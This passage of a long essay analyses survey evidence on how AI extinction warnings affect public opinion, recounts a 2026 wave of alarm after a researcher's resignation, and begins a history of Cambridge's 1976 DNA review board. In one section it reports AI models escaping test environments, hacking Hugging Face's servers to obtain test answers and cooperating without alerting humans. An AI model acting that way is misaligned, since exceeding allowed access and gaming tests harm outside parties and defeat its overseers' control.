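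The researchers assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items to sound like the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

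The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a scale from 1 to 10, on which ratings rose by 0.31 points, whereas a proportionate rise would have been about 0.56. The 0.31-point rise was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if no headline had any effect, three or four of that many tests would pass the usual threshold by chance. A few headlines probably raise this kind of concern slightly.

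Studies without a control group tend to report larger changes. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven items about AI from outlets such as CNN, *The Economist* and Fox News. Fifty people saw each item. On a scale from 0 to 10, average concern rose by between 0.7 points (a Fox News video) and 1.5 (the CNN and *Economist* items). The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, with the largest rise after a *Time* article in which the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called for AI development to be shut down.

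The Observatory also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted how many added AI to the list or moved it up after seeing the item. The share was 52 per cent for *The Economist* and about 30 per cent for each Fox News item. But people who have just read about AI causing extinction will naturally mention it when asked what could cause it. The question partly measures whether they were paying attention, and their answers might have been different a week later.

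The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more effective, because more than 80 per cent of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC and *Time*, compared with roughly 58 per cent for Fox News. That is plausible, but the items also differed in content. The Fox News video showed the White House responding to concerns, while the CNN video showed the computer scientist Stuart Russell arguing for a pause. With 50 people in each group, the gap between 52 and 30 per cent is 11 people. An experimenter could test the role of trust by putting different outlets' names on the same article.

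### A lecture at Harvard

A longer and more demanding warning might have a larger effect than a news item. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence. He talked for 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions at the end.

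About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same anonymous questions before and after. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Kestin and Soares also compared people by how much they had heard about the subject before.

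| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers moved the most. They had not started lower than anyone else, so they were not catching up. Random variation would not explain the change either, because all nine who changed their answer went up, and chance would have pushed some down. The fall among experts came from two people.

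The size of the change is less certain than its direction. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. Someone whose estimate rose from 59 to 61 per cent would therefore count as having moved 20 points. This is also why the median jumped from 50 to 70 per cent while the average rose by only 6.4 points.

The survey had no control group, and the speaker whose talk it evaluated was one of its two authors. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker after listening for an hour, even when they answer anonymously. Forty people answered before the talk but not after it, and some of them may have been unconvinced. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the result is weak evidence of how the general public would respond. Even so, six in ten people in this receptive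 audience gave the same answer after the hour-long talk as before it.

### Arguments, counterarguments and music

Written arguments changed opinion less. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in 2024, 500 of them in the main round (*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*). People estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round, 20 per cent raised their estimate, 15 per cent lowered it, and 65 per cent did not change it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. If the arguments had no effect, a gap that large between the numbers of people raising and lowering their estimates would still occur by chance about 6 or 7 times in 100.

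In an early round, however, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments were responsible, because estimates rose overall in later rounds without them. In public debate, people usually reply to a warning about AI within hours, so experiments that show the warning alone may overstate its effect. The Harvard audience heard objections and still became more worried, but the speaker was there to answer them.

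One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. Its heading presented it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but the text was only about how AI might contribute substantially to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, even though it was among the worst at raising estimates. This suggests that people's own reports of what persuades them may be unreliable.

The least effective argument was that experts are worried, which campaigners use most often in public. A reader of the post offered a good explanation. The argument gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction as an example of what experts believe, but the median participant had already said 11 per cent, so the experts' figure would have reassured anyone whose own estimate was above 5 per cent. With only about 45 people for each argument, the ranking could easily change if the poll were repeated. Even so, campaigners should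 find out what their audience already believes before they publish a probability.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics say extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. If the critics are right, people who read the extinction headlines should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how those headlines changed ratings of present harms, compared with reading nothing.

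| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Change | Significant after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| The same | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | No |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | No |
| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they happened | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
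| The same | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | No |

Only one of the seven results supports the critics, the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, and it did not recur in the third. The third experiment was large enough to rule out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of its ten-point scales, as calculated from its published figures. Participants in every group also considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

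This is good evidence that one set of headlines does not make individual readers care less about present harms. But the critics' main worry is about journalists, research funders and governments. A survey respondent can rate both dangers 8 out of 10, but a parliament with time for one AI bill has to choose what goes into it. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay that sets out both sides, argues that concern about extinction has probably not diverted attention or resources from present harms. A survey experiment cannot settle that question because it does not measure how institutions divide their attention and resources.

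Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they happened, about the same as the impact of present harms, or even of AI's benefits. This is strange, because human extinction would be worse than misinformation. Participants may not have imagined extinction literally, or may have given high scores to anything important. Either way, the scale does not capture the difference in severity that matters most to people who give these warnings.

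Gilardi concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate should not be "either-or", and the evidence on public opinion supports him.

### The message that came last

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who fear extinction from AI themselves, provide the strongest evidence against talking about it. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

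The study used maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages, and picked the best and worst of the four. Everyone saw each message three or four times, in different combinations. In its simplest form, a message's score is the share of its appearances in which people picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst. The method has an advantage over ordinary ratings, in which many people give everything a high mark, because it forces them to choose.

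Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, which did well whatever their wording. Messages about existential risk scored lowest, coming last or second to last in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Such a ranking is useful to a campaigner who has room for one message on a leaflet, but it cannot show how well any message works. Respondents pick a worst message each time they pick a best one, so the scores must average zero and something has to come last. A person who correctly judged the strength of four messages would pick the same best and worst whether the messages would lead 30, 29, 28 and 27 per cent of readers to sign a petition or only 4, 3, 2 and 1 per cent. The survey had no group that saw no message, did not measure opinions before and after, and did not offer anyone a petition to sign.

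People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. Jobs was the survey's winning theme, but in separate focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey also tested only three messages about extinction, which cannot represent everything one could say about it. With so few messages per theme, a single badly received one can lower the average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

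Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk through everyday concerns, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. The result suits Seismic's strategy. But the authors also write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had no obvious reason to want to find that such warnings fail to move others.

### Do people avoid thoughts of death?

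Trippenbach and colleagues offer several explanations for why messages about existential risk did poorly. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that they respond by defending their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. If so, people who hear that AI may kill everyone will tend to dismiss the message. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this happening with AI.

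Earlier research gives the idea little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues analyzed 248 studies, 89 of which used messages that mentioned death, and tested three predictions from the theory. The theory predicts, for instance, that mentioning death should strengthen a message that recommends something good for people's self-esteem, such as dieting, and weaken one that asks them to give up a source of self-esteem. The studies supported none of the three predictions. But the messages mostly concerned the reader's own health, and people in a study cannot easily walk away from them, so people might still avoid such messages in everyday life.

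The message test also counts against the explanation. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about existential risk, although both bring mass death to mind. The paper partly attributes the strength of the children theme to news reports of teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. It also shows that worldwide searches for "AI suicide" rose far above searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025, after one such report. People were evidently willing to think about death when it had happened to someone they could picture.

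The paper also gives a simpler explanation, that extinction by AI is abstract and unlike anything in people's experience. Other evidence fits this explanation better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* had 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a story about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable victim increased it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. In the AI Impacts poll, arguments about ordinary human activity getting out of control also raised estimates more than arguments about a new kind of being.

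If abstraction is the problem, campaigners could make extinction warnings more concrete instead of abandoning them. They could describe a real incident in which an AI system ignored its instructions, then explain how the same failure might be catastrophic in a more powerful system. None of the studies above tested this approach.

### Concern and motivation

In the Zurich experiments, Hoes and Gilardi compared an extinction warning with no warning, while in the message test, Trippenbach and colleagues compared one with warnings about other things. Suppose 2 per cent of people sign a petition after reading no message, 3 per cent after reading about extinction, and 5 per cent after reading about jobs. A comparison with a control group would show that the extinction message works, but a ranking would put it below the jobs message.

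The choice of message also depends on what a campaigner wants people to demand. Someone persuaded by a warning about jobs might ask for retraining or a tax on robots, which would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws that would also reduce the larger danger. They admit that it could instead lead only to age limits for chatbots. A campaigner who wants a treaty on superintelligence could therefore do better with a less popular message, if it persuades enough people.

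### From saying to signing

The best evidence on whether AI warnings lead people to act concerns warnings about jobs. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Three groups each read a different statement about automation and AI from a fictional politician, and a control group read none. The pessimistic statement predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers, the optimistic one predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI, and the balanced one combined the two. All participants could then support one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the effect of each statement in percentage points, compared with the control group.

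| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want government action but no more willing to sign something in support of it. This is surprising because the statement used the theme that later did best in the message test and, unlike a clock or a percentage, included a remedy. One reason may be that many people already agreed with it. In the control group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 per cent were willing to sign something. The statement raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic beforehand, much as the Harvard lecture mainly changed the views of newcomers. These people may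 have become worried without becoming willing to act.

Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent of people said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent signed one on the website, or roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would. Part of the gap is due to the design, because the polling company would not allow the link to appear until the end of the survey. Still, the gap is a reason for caution about claims that a message would make people "likely to take action".

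Battiston and colleagues could not match the real signatures to the statements people had read, so nobody knows whether the pessimistic statement affected signing. Even if they had been able to, so few people signed that they could have reliably detected only a large effect. With about 2,850 people in each group and a signing rate of 3 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 0.9 percentage points. A statement would have had to raise signatures by more than 40 per cent for the researchers to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

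There is even less evidence on whether extinction warnings lead people to act. Hoes and Gilardi say they measured support for a petition on responsible AI and whether people signed one, but their article reports no results for either. None of the AI studies above reports whether a warning led anyone to donate money or contact a representative.

### How long the effects last

The changes at Harvard, in the Observatory's surveys and in the AI Impacts poll were all measured immediately after the warning. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups in demand for government intervention or in support for any particular policy.

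The follow-up could have missed a small lasting effect. If those participants were evenly divided, each group had about 750 people, and the margin of error on a difference between two groups was about 5 points. The survey would probably have detected the original 6.7-point rise in demand for intervention if it had lasted in full, but it might have missed a remaining effect of 2 or 3 points. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also came between the two surveys, and events that large may have made participants forget the few paragraphs they had read about automation.

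A single statement only weakly imitates real news, which can repeat a warning for weeks and prompt people to discuss it with friends. Repetition may make the effect last longer, or it may make people stop listening, as some did with the Doomsday Clock. To find out, researchers would have to send warnings to randomly chosen people over several months, then offer a real petition both to them and to people who had received no warnings, and compare the responses.

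## The public alarm over AI in 2026

In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, and within days millions of people had learned that some of the people who build AI think it could kill everyone. The warning stayed in the news for weeks, whereas the warnings used in earlier experiments took only minutes to read. Much of the coverage centred on a colleague's estimate that the risk of extinction was above 10 per cent. It is hard to say how much of the alarm this estimate caused, because the messenger was also striking, two alarming incidents had recently occurred, and AI was progressing very rapidly.

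### A summer of warnings

OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that summer, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some of their tests while they added monitoring, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In OpenAI's case, a model under test hacked Hugging Face's servers to get the answers, according to Tang's *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (2026). Hundreds of AI agents worked together on the attack, and none of them tried to alert a human. OpenAI admitted afterwards that cheating had happened before, but this case came to light only because an outside company was harmed.

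Also in July, Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders meeting at the Vatican urged governments to halt the arms races in AI and nuclear weapons, and called on the public to mobilise (Diaz-Maurin 2026, *AI for peace*, in the Bulletin). Late in the month, more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international cooperation on how fast AI should be allowed to improve itself. Founders and chief scientists also signed, in a personal capacity.

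### The resignation and the reply

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic (The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026)). Coxon wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

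Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of competition, but did not call it fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped. He did not think private companies should decide alone whether to continue.

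Coxon's most quoted sentence did not include a probability, but by the next morning Evan Hubinger had given one. Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

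Two well-known researchers then supported the warning, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent was "a not unreasonable estimate". Paul Christiano, who was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, saw a meaningful risk of irreversibly losing control "in the very near term". He had already put the chance of an AI takeover at about 20 per cent in 2023, so the new part of his warning was how soon it might happen.

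The Associated Press wrote that Coxon's posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. A week later the first post had 169 million views, according to the count reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), and 791,000 likes, or one for every 214 views. About 100 million people also watched *The Day After* in 1983, but watching a whole film takes much more time than viewing a post.

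The story spread well beyond people who follow AI. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) says a friend who reports on arts and culture messaged to ask about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". On 15 September, in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, Brumfiel (2026) told American public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging.

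### How the number changed in the retelling

Hubinger had given a probability and a time period, and had said that this was his personal view. Other people often left out at least one of these when they repeated his estimate. Brown's summary in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) omits the probability. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *距“灭绝”仅85秒* (2026), recounts an interviewer's question that omits the time period.

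| Version | Probability | Period | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 9 September | More than 10% | Next decade | His own |
| Stanciuc, 9 September | Better than one in ten | A decade | "A serving executive" |
| Semafor, 10 September | 10% | None | A top Anthropic scientist |
| Brown, 17 September | None ("could") | "Within the decade" | People in the AI industry |
| Question in 凤凰网, late September | About 10% | None | Some researchers |

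The change of period matters most. Coxon's "end of the decade" is about four years away and Hubinger's "next decade" runs to 2036, while "within the decade" could mean either. If the yearly risk were constant, 10 per cent over ten years would be only about 4 per cent by 2030, so a reader who combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's date would think the danger more than twice as high as Hubinger's estimate implies.

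Even the correct figure meant different things inside and outside AI laboratories. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a laboratory can use a 10 per cent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders heard it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety announce before take-off that the next generation of planes had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

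Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who chairs the board that sets the Doomsday Clock, was asked the question in the Chinese account in an American interview of 25 September. Holz called AI an extremely urgent threat and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Asked about the 10 per cent estimate, he replied that we could finally start discussing these risks around the world, which welcomed the discussion without endorsing the estimate. Shapira (2026) had interviewed Holz earlier in the year and asked why the board did not treat rogue AI as the most urgent danger.

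### Opinion before the resignation

Awareness of the risk was already rising. Since December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts people as aware if they mention AI, robots or computers, but not if they only mention "technology". The share counted as aware rose from 7 per cent in December 2022 to 12 per cent in April 2023, 15 per cent in April 2024, 24 per cent in December 2025 and 34 per cent by August 2026.

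Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest result. The title overstates the finding, because the Observatory recruits about 300 people for each survey through Prolific, and people who take online surveys for money may hear more about AI than other Americans do. The Observatory calls this a rough measure, notes that some answers are not serious, and does not consider the 34 per cent very meaningful on its own.

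The rise in awareness is more convincing than the level, since the method stayed the same. With samples of 300, the 10-point increase from December to August has a margin of error of about 7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The Observatory also thinks awareness is growing faster than before. The monthly increase was nearly three times as large as in the previous period, but chance could produce a difference that big about one time in seven.

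In Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in 2022 to 52 per cent in 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. By contrast, awareness of AI as a cause of extinction nearly tripled between April 2023 and August 2026. Someone who already disliked AI because of their job could learn about the extinction risk without changing their answer to Pew's question.

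Other surveys did find that opinion of AI was worsening. In March, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year (Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026)). In polling by Bentley University and Gallup, reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten held a similar view, up from 31 per cent. The reasons people gave often concerned everyday life. Seven in ten expected AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and 65 per cent opposed an AI data centre in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise (The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026)).

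Many people also wanted government action before they had heard of Coxon. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65 per cent of respondents in an early 2026 survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans.

But few voters considered AI a leading political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters put AI among their top two issues. Since 25 per cent expected extinction and did not put AI in their top two, only about 2 per cent expected extinction and did. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with 5 or 6 per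 cent of everybody else. Expecting extinction apparently made almost no difference to whether voters ranked AI as a top issue.

### Opinion afterwards

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, more than two weeks after Coxon's post. They found that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026). The table compares this with two earlier polls, from Pew Research Center (2026) and YouGov (2026).

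| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71% | – | 2% | – |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

The polls show no sign of a surge. If anything, the September figure is lower than it looks, because hardly anyone in that poll was unsure. Excluding those who were unsure, 75 per cent of Pew's respondents had said "too quickly" in February. The pollsters worded their questions differently, though, so the comparison could miss a modest rise or fall. The question is also poorly suited to detecting a surge, since most people already thought AI was moving too fast, and they could think so because of jobs or power bills.

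The gap between the parties in concern about AI may have widened. In YouGov's poll at the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In late September the figures were 76 and 54 per cent. On 14 September, ten days before the later poll began, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and some Republicans may have followed his lead. Two polls by different organisations cannot establish that the gap widened or why, but a wider gap would be unwelcome to campaigners who wanted support from both parties.

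Polls that ask directly about extinction find high levels of concern. In September, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The Observatory's figure was less than half that, at 34 per cent, largely because Quinnipiac mentioned the danger and the Observatory left respondents to raise it themselves. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, 2026) compares the wording of five surveys and finds more negative than positive answers in each. The direction of opinion therefore seems solid, but measuring any change since September requires answers to the same question from before and after.

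*Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026) uses the term "existential mood" for a public's shared assumptions about extinction, such as whether it is possible, how probable it is and whether it could come soon. Pollsters have asked Americans about the first two but have seldom repeated a question at short intervals, so they could have missed a sudden change of mood in September.

It is also unclear whether AI became more salient. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults in the late September poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But the pollsters asked people to rate goals for AI policy, not to rank AI against inflation or health care.

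The equal ratings are relevant to the objection that talk of extinction crowds out other problems. In the week after the resignation, Lennard (2026) argued in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. After two weeks of extinction headlines, Americans still cared about jobs, and data centres were still prominent in major election races, which is consistent with the Zurich experiments.

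### What people did

Coxon's warning gave ordinary people nothing to do. Forlini complains that Coxon named no project to shut down, proposed no law and provided no documents that a regulator could act on. Coxon appealed mainly to other AI researchers, asking them to consider calling for different conditions. In Witte's terms, the warning combined an extreme threat with almost no efficacy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver worried about both robots and his job, told Ortutay and Sanders, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

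Some social media users told people to call their legislators, but no count of the calls seems to be public. Tang, writing in the same week, recommended using small AI models that run on a phone and keeping several people involved wherever AI does the work. These steps are easy, but they do nothing to slow the companies that worried Coxon. Tang accepts that shared international rules are necessary and offers this advice for use until they exist.

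A voter who had become alarmed about AI in September would also have found it hard to express that in the November midterm elections, except perhaps in a race where the candidates disagreed about a data centre. When adults were asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent the Republicans and 39 per cent neither.

The recorded protests were small. A photograph published with the article by Ortutay and Sanders shows a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall on 5 October, before a council hearing on AI safety. Nearly a million people marched in New York for the nuclear freeze in 1982, after more than two years of local organising around a single demand. A month is too short for a fair comparison, but no comparable march had taken place by December.

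### What companies and governments did

Companies responded faster than the public. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable way" of pacing the release of powerful models. On 12 September, four days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep outside evaluators permanently on site, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Both companies had such arrangements in place by mid-November. Anthropic had earlier dropped a stronger pledge, to halt development if it could not control the risks (The Straits Times, *'They're playing with our lives'*, 2026).

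On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon the day after the post and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He also invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the ban that month. By early December, lawmakers had also put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). One of them, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. Another, still a discussion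 draft, had a single Republican backer. None of these bills had become law.

President Trump's tone softened more than his policy did. Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, he announced a government task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", and in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". According to the Chinese account of the Holz interview, the United States and China also agreed to set up a dialogue on superintelligence. Trump had political reasons to appear more concerned, since 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of his handling of AI in the September poll.

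### Was it the number?

A 10 per cent estimate could hardly have caused the alarm by itself, because people had been hearing such figures for years from Hinton and others. Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20 per cent, and Amodei had told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly". In his first response, Sanders stressed that "the very people building this technology" admitted the danger, and he did not mention the 10 per cent figure.

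Tang and Axios both think Coxon's warning spread widely because Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. Coxon had also given up his Anthropic shares, which made it harder to dismiss the post as advertising for a company about to sell stock to the public. The political scientist Ian Bremmer found him less credible and was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job".

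However, being an insider was not enough, and bluntness may have mattered as much as job title. Several researchers had already left OpenAI over safety, and the 1,000 employees who signed the July letter included some far more senior than Coxon. The signatories asked for cooperation on the pace of development, while Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and that his employer had no plan to prevent it.

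There is better evidence that the incidents raised concern. The Observatory recorded the 34 per cent figure before Coxon resigned and Hubinger replied, so neither event can have caused the rise from 24 per cent. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and the summer's "rogue AI" stories caused it, and Forlini likewise thinks the Hugging Face attack gave people a tangible example. This fits the experiments in which vivid stories raised concern more than statistics did. But the two readings were eight months apart, and other developments in that time, such as the spread of AI at work and the fights over data centres, may also have contributed.

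AI progress explains the long rise in alarm since 2022 better than it explains one week in September. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of the incidents, because a weaker model could not have hacked Hugging Face. After 12 September, another possible cause was several executives' endorsement of slowing down, which intensified the debate over doomsday scenarios, according to Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). Anyone interviewed at the end of the month had probably heard about some combination of these.

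X could help separate Coxon's effect from Hubinger's by releasing hourly figures. If the first post was already spreading at full speed before Hubinger replied, his number cannot have added much to its reach. Weekly polls asking the Observatory's question would have shown whether awareness jumped after the summer incidents, after the September posts, or at neither time. They would have needed more than 300 people a week, because with a sample of that size only a change of about 8 points or more would be distinguishable from chance.

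A survey experiment could directly test the effect of the 10 per cent figure. Researchers would write eight versions of the same warning, varying whether it includes the figure, whether it comes from an Anthropic researcher or an outside academic, and whether it describes the Hugging Face attack. If 500 people read each version, researchers could estimate the difference between the 2,000 who saw the figure and the 2,000 who did not to within about 3 percentage points. They could also test, less precisely, whether the figure has an effect only when the Anthropic researcher gives it.

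The effect of AI progress is harder to test this way, since researchers can't hide two years of new models from half of a sample. Comparing countries might help, because people in many countries use the same models, but the resignation was probably much bigger news in some than in others. If awareness rose just as fast where few people had heard of Coxon, he and Hubinger would have caused little of the increase.

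## Citizens asked to judge a feared technology

Unlike members of a citizens' panel, people who read in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone could not question the researchers who said so. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to judge genetic experiments. Britain held a national debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, and since 2023 governments, universities and AI companies have organised panels on AI. Of these, only the Cambridge group had to decide about the danger people feared most.

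### The Cambridge board

In the 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and insert it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause an epidemic. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, when Harvard planned a special laboratory for this work, the Cambridge city council held two hearings before overflow crowds, on 23 June and 7 July 1976. The first hearing opened with high-school students singing "This Land is Your Land", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

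At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended for another three months. The moratorium stopped only experiments graded P3 or P4 by the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency. The grades reflected the laboratory precautions an experiment needed, from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory.

It also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens. The city manager rejected this idea in a letter to the council because he thought it would divide the board into hostile camps (City of Cambridge, 1976). He also saw a problem with letting scientists control experiments in which they had an interest. He therefore approached residents "from different walks of life" who he thought could be unbiased, including a director of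 a local family charity and a Catholic nun.

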